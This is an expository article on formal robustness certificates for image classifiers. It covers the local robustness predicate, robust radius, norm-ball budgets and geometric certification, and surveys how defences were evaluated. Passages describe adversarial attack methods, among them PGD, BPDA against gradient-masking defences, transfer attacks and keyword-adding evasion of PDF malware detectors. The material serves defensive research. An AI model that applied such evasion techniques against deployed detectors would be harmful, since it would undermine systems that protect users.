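# Formal robustness certificates for classifiers: the local robustness predicate, the local certificate and robustness accuracy

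## Classifiers, small perturbations and the limits of testing

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size to a particular input can make a classifier give it a wrong label. A classifier is a machine-learning system that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes. Researchers turned to such proofs because image classifiers with excellent test results fail on pictures that look, to a person, identical to ones they get right, and because attacking a classifier has proved an unreliable way to measure this weakness.

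Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, organise the subject around three definitions: the condition for a classifier to be robust at one input, the certificate that proves this condition, and the probability that the condition holds for a random input. The failures that motivate these definitions have also occurred outside the laboratory. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mention autonomous vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes because of altered images, and a system that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs.

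### Scores, distances and the ball

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. From this list the classifier computes one score per class, and its output is the class with the highest score. Take an image of three grey pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a classifier with two classes:

score of A = x₁ + 2x₂

score of B = x₃ + 0.27

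On this image A scores 1.20 and B scores 1.17, so the output is A. A neural network works the same way, but its formula is far longer and the constants in it, the weights, come from training on labelled examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the scores vary continuously with the input, while the label changes abruptly when one score overtakes another.

The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it, which is a rule that turns a list of differences into a single number. The two main norms in this field are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest difference, ignoring signs. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is ordinary straight-line distance. For example, changing x to z = (0.23, 0.46, 0.90) gives differences of 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The ℓ∞ distance between x and z is 0.04, and the ℓ2 distance is √(0.0009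 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

The attack budget, written ε, is the largest distance by which an attacker may move the input. The ball is the set of all inputs at most ε away from the original. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, the ball around x is a cube in which the first pixel may lie anywhere from 0.16 to 0.24, the second from 0.46 to 0.54 and the third from 0.86 to 0.94. The point z is on the surface of this cube. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.04, the ball is round and z lies outside it, so a budget must be stated together with its norm. Chen and colleagues use ℓ∞ throughout, which lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by up to ε.

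### Adversarial examples

The toy classifier gives A a score of 1.15 and B a score of 1.17 on z, so the label flips to B. If A was the right answer, z is an adversarial example, which is an input very close to a real one, built so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the term with a picture of a panda and a second picture that looks the same to the human eye but that the network labels as something else.

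An attacker can do little with three pixels, but real images have many more, and small changes add up. If a score adds n pixels with weights of +1 or −1, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by nε. If the pixels instead move up or down by ε at random, most of the movement cancels and the shift is typically about √n times ε. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the deliberate shift is 784ε and the random one is about 28ε, so a deliberate change can cause errors that random noise of the same size almost never causes.

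Two groups found the phenomenon independently. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) gave their attacker full knowledge of the classifier and an attack budget, set as a maximum distance from the original input. They altered an image of a "3" until the classifier labelled it a "7". They also attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. Removing keywords can corrupt a PDF, so they allowed their attacker only to add them. Five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear detector almost every time.

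In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, and for every image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. They describe adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image will rarely find.

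How well an attack works depends on what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, while a white-box attacker knows the network, its weights and any defence around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes a white-box attacker who knows how a randomised defence draws its random numbers at run time but cannot predict the draws.

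Secrecy is weak protection, so assuming a white-box attacker is less generous than it may look. When Biggio and colleagues tested an attacker who did not know the trained detector and had to build a substitute from 100 sample files, the attack succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. Some of the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. A guarantee that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against anyone who knows less.

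The most useful quantity for a white-box attacker is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the classifier's error grows as each pixel changes. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, moves the image back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times.

### Accuracy, the distribution and the test set

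Accuracy, in the definition of Chen and colleagues, is a probability:

Pr₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [F(x) = y]

Here F is the classifier, x is an input, y is its correct label, and D is the data distribution, which gives the probability of each labelled input. Researchers don't have D in full, so they report the share of a test set that the classifier gets right. A test set is a finite collection of labelled examples kept out of training. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, so a classifier that gets 9,501 of them right has a test accuracy of 95.01%. Its accuracy over D is probably close to that, though a fresh set of 10,000 images would give a slightly different figure.

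Neither number reflects adversarial examples, which have so little probability under D that a classifier can be right on nearly every image drawn from D and still have an adversarial example very close to each one. So researchers also report attack accuracy, which they measure by running an attack on every test image within a fixed budget and counting the images that the classifier still gets right. Many papers call this figure robust accuracy, a name that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces to work by Madry and colleagues, who measured it under PGD with a fixed number of steps. The paper also warns that the figure is very sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation.

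### Why surviving an attack proves little

That sensitivity has repeatedly misled researchers, most clearly about preprocessing defences, which transform an image before passing it to an ordinary network. These defences take little compute and leave the network unchanged. A simple version rounds every colour value to the nearest of, say, eight levels, in the hope of removing the attacker's change.

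Rounding also interferes with the test through an effect called gradient masking. With eight equally spaced levels from 0 to 1, the values 0.46 and 0.47 both become 3/7. A tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails and attack accuracy looks high, even though the ball may contain many adversarial examples.

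Athalye and colleagues built an attack for this situation, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the scores, and a backward pass, which traces the error back to the pixels. BPDA runs the forward pass through the real defence, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that has no usable gradient with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. Since a rounded image resembles the original, the replacement can be a function that returns the image unchanged. Chen and colleagues used a closer approximation, a weighted average of the colour levels in which the nearest levels count most. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Its successes are still real, because the attacker checks every candidate image on the actual system.

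Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, using BPDA and two related techniques. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, using an attack of their own design, but accuracy fell to 0% under BPDA.

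Chen and colleagues found much the same for rounding. They placed an eight-level rounding step in front of a network trained only on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With rounding, accuracy was 83.66% on clean images and 9.12% under a 40-step BPDA attack with a budget of 2, apparently on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255. Without rounding, the same network scored 95.01% and 4.20%. Rounding therefore lowered clean accuracy by about eleven points and raised accuracy under attack by about five, though a better attack could reduce that gain.

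Masking can also arise without anyone designing it. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study of classifiers that read marked ballots, found networks so confident in their outputs that the computer's limited numerical precision turned the gradient into zero. Biggio and colleagues had earlier seen something similar. Their neural networks seemed much harder to evade than their other detectors because the score was nearly flat around most malicious files, which stopped the search after a few steps. The search continued once they added a term that pulled it towards legitimate files.

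*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that the field has learned to test defences properly. The defence combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of the network. Against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks that needs no tuning, it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Further attacks, all using existing techniques, then lowered its accuracy step by step. PGD with 500 steps brought it to 54.0%. Building the adversarial images on a copy without the defence's unusual voting rule, and then transferring them, brought it to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the defence's randomness brought it to 27.5%, and further tuning brought it to 11.3%.

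The episode also shows that an attack can overstate a defence's vulnerability. In the first version of the report, a programming bug let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, so some of the reported successes lay outside the ball. One of the defence's developers found the bug. The corrected evaluation saves each adversarial image to disk, and a separate program checks it against the original defence and data.

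Some defences do withstand repeated attack. The best known is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what its inventors had claimed, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it as robust in practice, though it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. One failed under BPDA, but another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost little accuracy under any attack in the study. The paper also looked for signs that realism masks gradients and found none. This is decent evidence, and better than most of the defeated defences had, but it covers only the attacks that were tried.

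Athalye and colleagues point out that breaking a defence takes only one successful attack, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The ball contains far too many images to check them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with a budget of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, each can take up to five values, which makes about 10²¹⁴⁷ images around a single photograph. A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust at that input, but when an attack fails, a harmful change may still exist within the budget, and only a proof can rule it out.

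## The local robustness predicate

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. Chen and colleagues give one in their definition of the local robustness predicate. A predicate is a statement that becomes true or false once its variables have values, and this one has two variables, an input x and its correct label y:

R(x, y) ≡ { F(T(z)) = y for any ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε }

The sign ≡ means "is by definition". Here z is an input the attacker might submit, and ‖z − x‖ is its distance from x, so the condition on the right keeps z inside the ball. T is a preprocessing step, such as rounding colour values, and F is the classifier applied to its output, so F(T(z)) is the label the complete system gives z. If F stands for the complete system, the formula shortens to F(z) = y.

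Here "for any" means "for every", so a single counterexample, a point in the ball with a wrong label, makes R false. If it meant "for at least one", as it can in everyday English, R would be nearly worthless, because a correct output at x itself would make it true.

The three-pixel classifier from the previous section gives class A the score x₁ + 2x₂ and class B the score x₃ + 0.27. On x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), the margin, the lead of the winning class over its closest rival, is 0.03. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε reduces the margin most by lowering the first two pixels by ε and raising the third by ε. This takes 3ε from A's score and adds ε to B's, so the margin shrinks by 4ε. At ε = 0.005 the margin cannot fall below 0.01, which proves that R(x, A) is true. R(x, A) is false at ε = 0.04, because the adversarial example from the previous section is a counterexample.

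### Correct and stable

R joins two simpler claims. One is that the classifier is correct at x. The other is stability, which means that its output is the same, right or wrong, on the whole ball. The proof takes two lines:

- If R(x, y) is true, every point of the ball gets the label y. The output is therefore stable, and it is correct at x, which lies in its own ball at distance 0.
- If F is stable on the ball and F(x) = y, then F(z) = F(x) = y for every z in the ball, so R(x, y) is true.

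Many authors use "robustness" to mean only stability. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, define local robustness by comparing the output at each nearby point with the output at the original point, without using the true label. Chen and colleagues also describe the attacker's goal as a changed output, F(T(z)) ≠ F(T(x)), but shortly afterwards they define R with the correct label y.

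Stability and R can differ only when the classifier is wrong at x. If it labels a stop sign "speed limit" throughout the ball, it is stable, but R is false at every budget, including zero. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out that a network which always makes the same incorrect prediction passes any test that checks only whether the prediction changes.

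Stability can be reduced to R by checking R for each possible label in turn, because the output is stable exactly when one of these checks succeeds. A simpler method is to run the classifier on x and check R only with the label it outputs, but Wurm (2024) warns in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that this can fail in theory. Some networks contain functions, such as exponentials, that a computer cannot evaluate exactly, so it may be unable to determine which of two very close scores is larger.

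### Three ways to judge a perturbed input

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three incompatible definitions of an adversarial example in the literature. All of them start from a perturbed point x′ near x and look at the classifier's output there. They differ in what they compare it with:

- **Prediction change:** the output at x′ differs from the output at x.
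- **Corrupted instance:** the output at x′ differs from the true label of x.
- **Error region:** the output at x′ differs from the true label of x′.

R(x, y) is true exactly when the ball contains no adversarial example in the corrupted-instance sense, while stability means that the prediction does not change within the ball. A problem with one feature is enough to show that all three notions differ. Suppose the true class is A below 0.50 and B at 0.50 and above, and the classifier switches from A to B at its own threshold.

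| Classifier's threshold | Input | Budget | Prediction change in the ball? | Corrupted instance? | Error-region point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.04 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | no | no | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | yes | yes | no |

The classifier with the misplaced threshold is wrong at 0.52, but its output is stable there. At 0.45 it outputs A throughout the ball, so it satisfies R, although the true class from 0.50 to 0.55 is B. The classifier with its threshold at 0.50 makes no errors, but R is false for it at 0.45 because its output correctly changes at 0.50, inside the ball.

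Two assumptions remove these disagreements. If the classifier's output at x is the true label of x, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. If the true label stays the same across the ball, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity", the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide. They accept both assumptions when the original and perturbed pictures look alike to people and the classifier labels the original correctly.

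Diochnos and colleagues studied a problem in which small changes do alter the true label. An input is a string of n random bits, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. The true rule is a monotone conjunction, which outputs 1 if certain positions all hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. The learned classifier is also a monotone conjunction, possibly over other positions. For each definition, Diochnos and colleagues calculated how many bits an attacker must flip on average.

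Under the prediction-change definition, an attacker needs k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ bit flips on average, where k is the number of positions in the learned classifier. A random string has zeros in about half of these positions, and the attacker has to turn all of them into 1s. The 2⁻ᵏ term comes from the rare strings that the classifier already labels 1, where a single flip is enough. The average doesn't depend on the true rule. Under the error-region definition, the number of flips grows with the size of the smaller conjunction, learned or true, and is infinite if the two are identical.

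They then ran a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, on strings of 100 bits. FIND-S starts with all 100 positions. For each training string whose true label is 1, it drops the positions where that string has a 0. If the true rule uses 20 positions, only about one string in a million has the label 1. A training set of 7,232 strings will almost certainly contain none, so the classifier keeps all 100 positions. It is still right on nearly every random string, because it and the true rule both output 0.

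Changing this classifier's prediction takes about 50 flips, and the corrupted-instance figure is almost the same, but causing an error takes only about ten. The attacker flips the roughly ten zeros among the 20 positions in the true rule, which makes the true label 1 while the classifier still outputs 0. The classifier therefore looks about five times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region definition. When the true rule had at most eight positions, FIND-S learned it exactly, so error-region robustness was infinite, even though about four flips would change the prediction for a rule with eight positions.

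The experiment used uniformly random bit strings, which are very different from photographs, and a second algorithm, which keeps its conjunctions short, produced much smaller differences. The experiment shows only that high accuracy on the original inputs does not make the definitions interchangeable if a perturbation available to the attacker can change the true label.

Learning theorists have other names for two of the three. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) call the corrupted-instance sense, which is R, "constant-in-the-ball" because the output must equal the label of x throughout the ball. They call the error-region sense "exact-in-the-ball" because the output must match the true label at each point in the ball. They think the constant version suits problems whose classes lie far apart, while the exact version may be better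 when many inputs lie near a true boundary.

Under the constant version, a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, can satisfy R on more inputs than the true rule when many inputs lie near a boundary. Gourdeau (2023) proves this in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*. A constant classifier satisfies R at every budget on all inputs of the class it outputs and at no budget on the rest. For example, suppose the inputs are random bit strings whose true label is 1 only if two particular bits are both 1, and the attacker can flip one bit. The classifier that always outputs 0 satisfies R on the three quarters of strings whose label is 0. The true rule satisfies R only on the quarter of strings where both bits are 0, because a single flip can change the label of any other string.

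No classifier can satisfy R at two inputs with different labels that lie no more than 2ε apart, because the point halfway between them belongs to both balls and would need both labels. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, warn of such inconsistent specifications, though they think the examples in most datasets lie far enough from the boundaries. Gourdeau is more doubtful about handwritten digits and shows a 3 that one could easily turn into an 8. Whether this is a problem in practice depends on ε.

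Researchers nevertheless mostly use R or stability, because checking the error-region version requires the true label of every point in the ball, and Wang and colleagues note that these labels are usually unavailable. Checking R requires only one true label, which the dataset supplies.

### The robust radius

A yes-or-no answer at one budget leaves open how much room there is. The robust radius of an input is the supremum of the budgets at which the output is stable:

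r(x) = sup { ε ≥ 0 : F(z) = F(x) for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε }

The supremum is the smallest number that none of these budgets exceeds. If some inputs get a different label, r(x) is also the distance from x to the set of those inputs. In the three-pixel example, the margin of 0.03 shrinks by up to 4ε, so the ℓ∞ radius is 0.03/4 = 0.0075. In the ℓ2 norm, the margin shrinks fastest when the pixels move in the proportions (−1, −2, 1). It falls by √6 per unit of distance in that direction, so the radius is 0.03/√6, or about 0.0122.

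A larger ball contains every smaller ball with the same centre, so if R is true at one budget, it is true at all smaller ones. As ε grows, R can turn from true to false but never back. For a correctly classified input, the change happens at r(x). For a misclassified input, R is false at every budget, however large the radius.

When ε = r(x) = 0.0075, the attacker can reach the corner (0.1925, 0.4925, 0.9075), where A and B both score 1.1775. R(x, A) is then true if the program breaks ties in favour of A and false if it favours B. Chen and colleagues use a closed ball, which includes points at distance exactly ε. An open ball of radius 0.0075 excludes those points, so the label is A throughout it under either tie rule.

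Within one classifier, the closed ball at the robust radius can be safe for some inputs and unsafe for others. Izza and Marques-Silva trained a one-feature model that outputs class 1 when its input is at least about 0.6946, and class 0 below that. The input 0.7 has a robust radius of about 0.0054, and the closed ball of that radius is safe because the boundary point also gets class 1. The input 0.4 has a robust radius of about 0.2946, and its closed ball is not safe because it contains the same boundary point, while 0.4 gets class 0.

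### Stronger and weaker predicates

R depends only on which class has the highest score. Casadio and colleagues compare it with conditions on the scores. *Strong classification robustness* requires the probability that the network assigns to the true class to stay above a threshold η on the whole ball. If η is at least 0.5, no other class can have a higher probability, so the condition implies R. With η = 0.4 it does not, because the true class could have probability 0.45 and another class 0.50. R does not imply the strong version with η = 0.5. A network with ten classes might give the true class 0.30 and every other class less than 0.10 at all points of the ball, which satisfies R but is far below the threshold. The strong version exists mainly for training, because the operation that picks the highest score has no usable gradient.

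Two further conditions limit how much the scores can change. Under *standard robustness*, they change by at most δ anywhere in the ball, and under *Lipschitz robustness*, by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε. The converse is false because standard robustness allows the scores to jump by δ over an arbitrarily short distance.

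Neither condition implies R or is implied by it. Casadio and colleagues describe a blurry digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the label becomes 9, the scores have hardly changed, but R is false. If a small change raises it to 91%, the scores have changed a lot, but the label is the same and R may well be true. Both conditions also compare the scores with those at x, so a confidently wrong prediction can satisfy them.

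Casadio and colleagues regard these cases as faults of R and advise against using it where possible. Their complaint is reasonable if the goal is a network whose confidence makes sense. But the claim that no attacker within the budget can obtain a wrong label concerns only the label. Limits on how much the scores can change help support that claim only when the margin at x is too large for those changes to alter the label. Several certificates use this idea.

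They measured this gap by training small networks on pictures of clothing and using the verifier Marabou to check 200 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. A network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness (δ = 10) on every image, but R on only 34.0%. A network trained for standard robustness satisfied it on 65.8% of images and R on 2.0%. No network satisfied the Lipschitz condition (L = 10) on any image.

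Some conditions are more lenient. An image may show both a dog and a ball, and a small change that swaps the two labels would hardly matter. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) therefore uses top-k robustness, which requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same on the whole perturbation ball. With k = 1 this is stability. With k = 2 it neither implies stability nor follows from it, because swapping the top two classes breaks only stability, while swapping the second and third breaks only top-2 robustness. The paper's relaxed version accepts an input if the condition holds for at least one k up to a chosen limit. Stability implies this version because k = 1 is allowed, and R implies it too.

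Another way to relax R is to tolerate a small share of misclassified points. Wang and colleagues build on statistical robustness, the probability that a random perturbation changes the output. To evaluate a whole network, they compare the perturbed output with the true label instead of the output at x, as R does. If R holds and the random perturbations stay within the ball, the probability of a wrong label is zero. The converse fails because the misclassified points may form a set that has probability zero under random sampling.

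This measure suits cases where there is no attacker. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on imperfect equipment. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random disturbances overall to one that is fully robust on 80% of scans but often misclassifies the rest when noise is added. The measure is close to useless against an attacker. When Casadio and colleagues sampled points at random from the balls, more than 98% satisfied strong classification robustness. Verification with Marabou showed that even the weaker R held on only 2.0% of the clothing images for a much smaller network trained for the same property, with 30 neurons in its first layer instead of 100.

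### Robustness at every input

R concerns a single labelled input, whereas *global robustness* requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that, for real-valued inputs and any ε > 0, only a constant classifier is globally robust.

Suppose a classifier gives label A to one input and label B to another. If the straight line between them is divided into steps no longer than ε, the label must change during at least one step, so the two ends of that step are within ε of each other but have different labels. The same reasoning applies in any connected input space, meaning one that does not fall into separate pieces, because a chain of such steps joins any two points in it. It also applies to inputs with discrete values, such as whole-numbered pixels, once the budget is large enough to change one value by the smallest increment. With a smaller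 budget, the attacker cannot change the input at all.

Izza and Marques-Silva's proof establishes that unstable inputs exist near the classifier's decision boundaries. It does not affect a claim about a particular input further away, and their own one-feature classifier is stable around 0.7 at every budget below 0.0054. The proof therefore does not support their conclusions that robustness certification is futile and that any tool which declares a network locally robust must be mistaken. Their objection does hold against loosely worded claims. One published definition that they quote calls a classifier certifiably robust if a guarantee is available "for any input", and no useful classifier can meet that definition. A proof for every image in a test set also does not extend to every image that could exist.

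Wurm describes one way around this problem, which is to count a tie as a win for either class. A classifier can then be globally robust if strips of exactly equal scores separate neighbouring classes, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such strips. A more practical proposal, which Izza and Marques-Silva also discuss, is to let the classifier abstain on inputs where it cannot guarantee a stable answer. Wurm notes that standard and Lipschitz robustness, which limit changes in the scores, both have sensible global versions because scores can change gradually between inputs, while a label has to switch at some point.

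## Choosing the attack budget

R and the robust radius both depend on which changes the attacker may make. If S(x) is the set of inputs that an attacker might submit in place of x, the predicate has a more general form:

R_S(x, y) ≡ { F(z) = y for every z in S(x) }

The ball is one choice of S(x). Brau and colleagues define robustness for any distance between inputs, and note that both robustness and its certification require deciding what "small" means. Once that is decided, a proof can establish that the classifier outputs y on all of S(x), but not that real attackers stay inside S(x) or that y is still the right answer everywhere in it. Those two claims require evidence about attackers and about how people read images.

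### What common budgets allow

A common ℓ∞ budget for image classifiers is 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each. On CIFAR-10, common budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. All three assume pixel values from 0 to 1. Image files store these values in 256 levels, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255. The table gives the largest change each budget permits, with levels rounded down.

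| Budget | Change to one value alone | Change to every value at once | ℓ2 length of the largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 0.3, MNIST (784 values) | 76 levels | 76 levels | 8.4 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | 8 levels | 8 levels | 1.74 |
| ℓ2 0.5, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | 127 levels | 2 levels | 0.5 |

The MNIST budget of ε = 0.3 is large. An attacker can raise the black background to 0.3 and lower the white ink to 0.7, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.4. At ε = 0.4 the remaining contrast is 0.2. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can satisfy R on digits of more than one class.

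On CIFAR-10, 8 levels are about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 127 levels, 254 of the 3,072 values by 8 levels each, or all of them by 2 levels each.

### How ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls compare

For any change v to an input with d values,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖v‖∞

The left side is an equality when only one value changes, and the right side when all values change by the same amount. An ℓ2 ball of radius r therefore lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius r and contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d. For the three-pixel classifier, the ratio of the ℓ2 radius to the ℓ∞ radius must lie between 1 and √3, or about 1.73. Its ℓ2 radius of 0.0122 is 1.63 times its ℓ∞ radius of 0.0075.

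The choice of norm makes little difference for an input with three values, but it matters for a CIFAR-10 photograph, where √d is about 55.4. A proof of robustness at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.009, or 2.3 levels. Covering 8 levels would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Conversely, a proof at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 0.031, so neither proof implies robustness at the other CIFAR-10 budget.

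In *Position*, a critique of certified robustness, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) derive the conversion for any pair of such norms. They warn that an attacker can look for a harmful change in whichever norm the certificate covers poorly.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports the effect of such a mismatch. The paper certifies detectors of malicious network traffic in the ℓ2 norm but states the attacker's budget in ℓ∞, a gap it calls its most important boundary condition. On one dataset, a detector built on the language model LLaMA3-8B was correct and certified on 76.2% of samples at a radius of 0.05, and on 69.4% at 0.187, the radius the paper uses for the ℓ∞ threat. With Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 67.5% to 55.0%. The larger radius is only 3.7 times the smaller one, and photographs need a much larger conversion factor.

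### Sets that are not norm balls

Biggio and colleagues let their attacker add keywords to a PDF but not remove them, a rule that no ball can express. Other realistic changes also need sets of their own:

- **Spatial deformation** moves the contents of an image by short distances instead of changing their brightness. S(x) contains every warped copy of x in which no point moves further than a set limit.
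- **A patch** replaces one small region with anything the attacker likes. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels can go in 784 places and gives the attacker free choice of 75 colour values.
- **Word substitution** swaps words in a text for listed synonyms. S(x) is finite but can be enormous: a sentence of 20 words with four synonyms each has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion.

Enlarging the ball to include such changes does not work. Shifting a thin white stroke by two pixels can turn white pixels black. This is an ℓ∞ distance of 1, and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image.

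Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, handle rotation, shifting, scaling and similar changes with a system called DeepG. For rotations of up to 30° either way, the predicate becomes:

R_rot(x, y) ≡ { F(Rot(x, φ)) = y for every φ from −30° to 30° }

The attacker now chooses a single angle φ instead of 784 pixel values. DeepG computes each pixel of the rotated image by tracing the pixel's position back to a point in the original and taking a weighted average of the four pixels around that point. Scaling, shifting, contrast and brightness each add parameters with their own ranges.

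Because a range contains infinitely many angles, DeepG computes two straight lines that enclose each pixel's value over the whole range of angles φ. In the paper's example, a pixel's value drops from 0.98 at 0.1 radians (about 6°) to 0.44 at 0.7 radians (about 40°). DeepG uses five sampled angles to compute a candidate lower line, 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line might rise above the true value between the samples, so an optimisation step bounds the possible overshoot at 0.10. Lowering the line by that amount gives a proven lower bound, 0.97 − 0.90φ. A verifier then checks every image whose pixels all lie between their lower and upper lines, including many images that are not rotations of x.

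Balunović and colleagues drew 100 test images for each experiment and discarded those that the network misclassified unperturbed. For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, DeepG certified 87.8% of the rest, while an earlier method that bounds each pixel by two constants certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 77.0% and 0%. When they combined 5% scaling, 5° rotation and slight changes in contrast and brightness, DeepG certified 34.0%. None of these proofs covers a rotated image to which the attacker also adds a little noise, because that image is in neither the rotation set nor a small ball around x.

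### The argument for norm balls

Most work on certification still uses norm balls. The argument for them has three premises: small changes keep the true label, attackers make small changes, and a model that fails on small changes is untrustworthy elsewhere. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the practice in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp is the family of norms that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞). They point out that nobody should expect a classifier's output to stay the same when a change is large enough to alter the meaning of an image. The argument therefore holds only if the ball is small enough to exclude such changes.

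### Label changes inside the ball

Mangal and colleagues prove that certification limits the damage a norm-bounded attacker can do, assuming that natural inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant on the ball around each natural input. They cite measurements that support the first assumption on standard datasets.

Those measurements do not establish the second, because they compare only images already in the dataset, and an attacker can build a new one. People may read the new image as a 3 even if every 3 in the dataset is far away.

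Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built such images, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples. In these, the change alters the true label but not the classifier's output. They generated 100 images automatically for each norm they studied and made 50 more by hand. Forty people labelled the results, with a threshold of 70% agreement.

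One of the networks they tested had a proof of R for 87% of MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on only about 60% of the automatically generated images and 12% of those made by hand. The proofs were correct because the network's output does stay constant in those balls. But people no longer saw the original digit, so keeping the same label was a mistake. In the terms of Diochnos and colleagues, the ball contained error-region points but no corrupted instances.

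Tramèr and colleagues made those images to change the human label, so the 12% is not an error rate for ordinary use. The budget of 0.4 is also extreme, leaving a contrast of only 0.2 between ink and background. Even so, the experiment disproves the premise for this budget and undermines the idea that certifying a larger radius is always an improvement. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already argued, from constructed examples and experiments, that making a model robust to small perturbations can make it more vulnerable to changes that alter the human label.

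The opposite error occurs when the classifier changes its output and a person would accept the new label. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases among the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, found on 1,000 random images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one case, the classifier's label changed from 0 to 6, and the altered image does resemble a 6.

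They could not show every counterexample to a person, so they used nine other MNIST classifiers instead and accepted any label that at least three of them gave. For one network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, this method accepted the new label in 48 of 695 counterexamples. They then checked all 695 by hand. Thirteen of the 48 were real errors, and 44 of the other 647 had a label that a person would accept. The corrected total of acceptable labels is 79, or 11.4%, although the paper prints 12.86%. The same check on a CIFAR-10 network at the same budget gives 35 of 615, or 5.7%.

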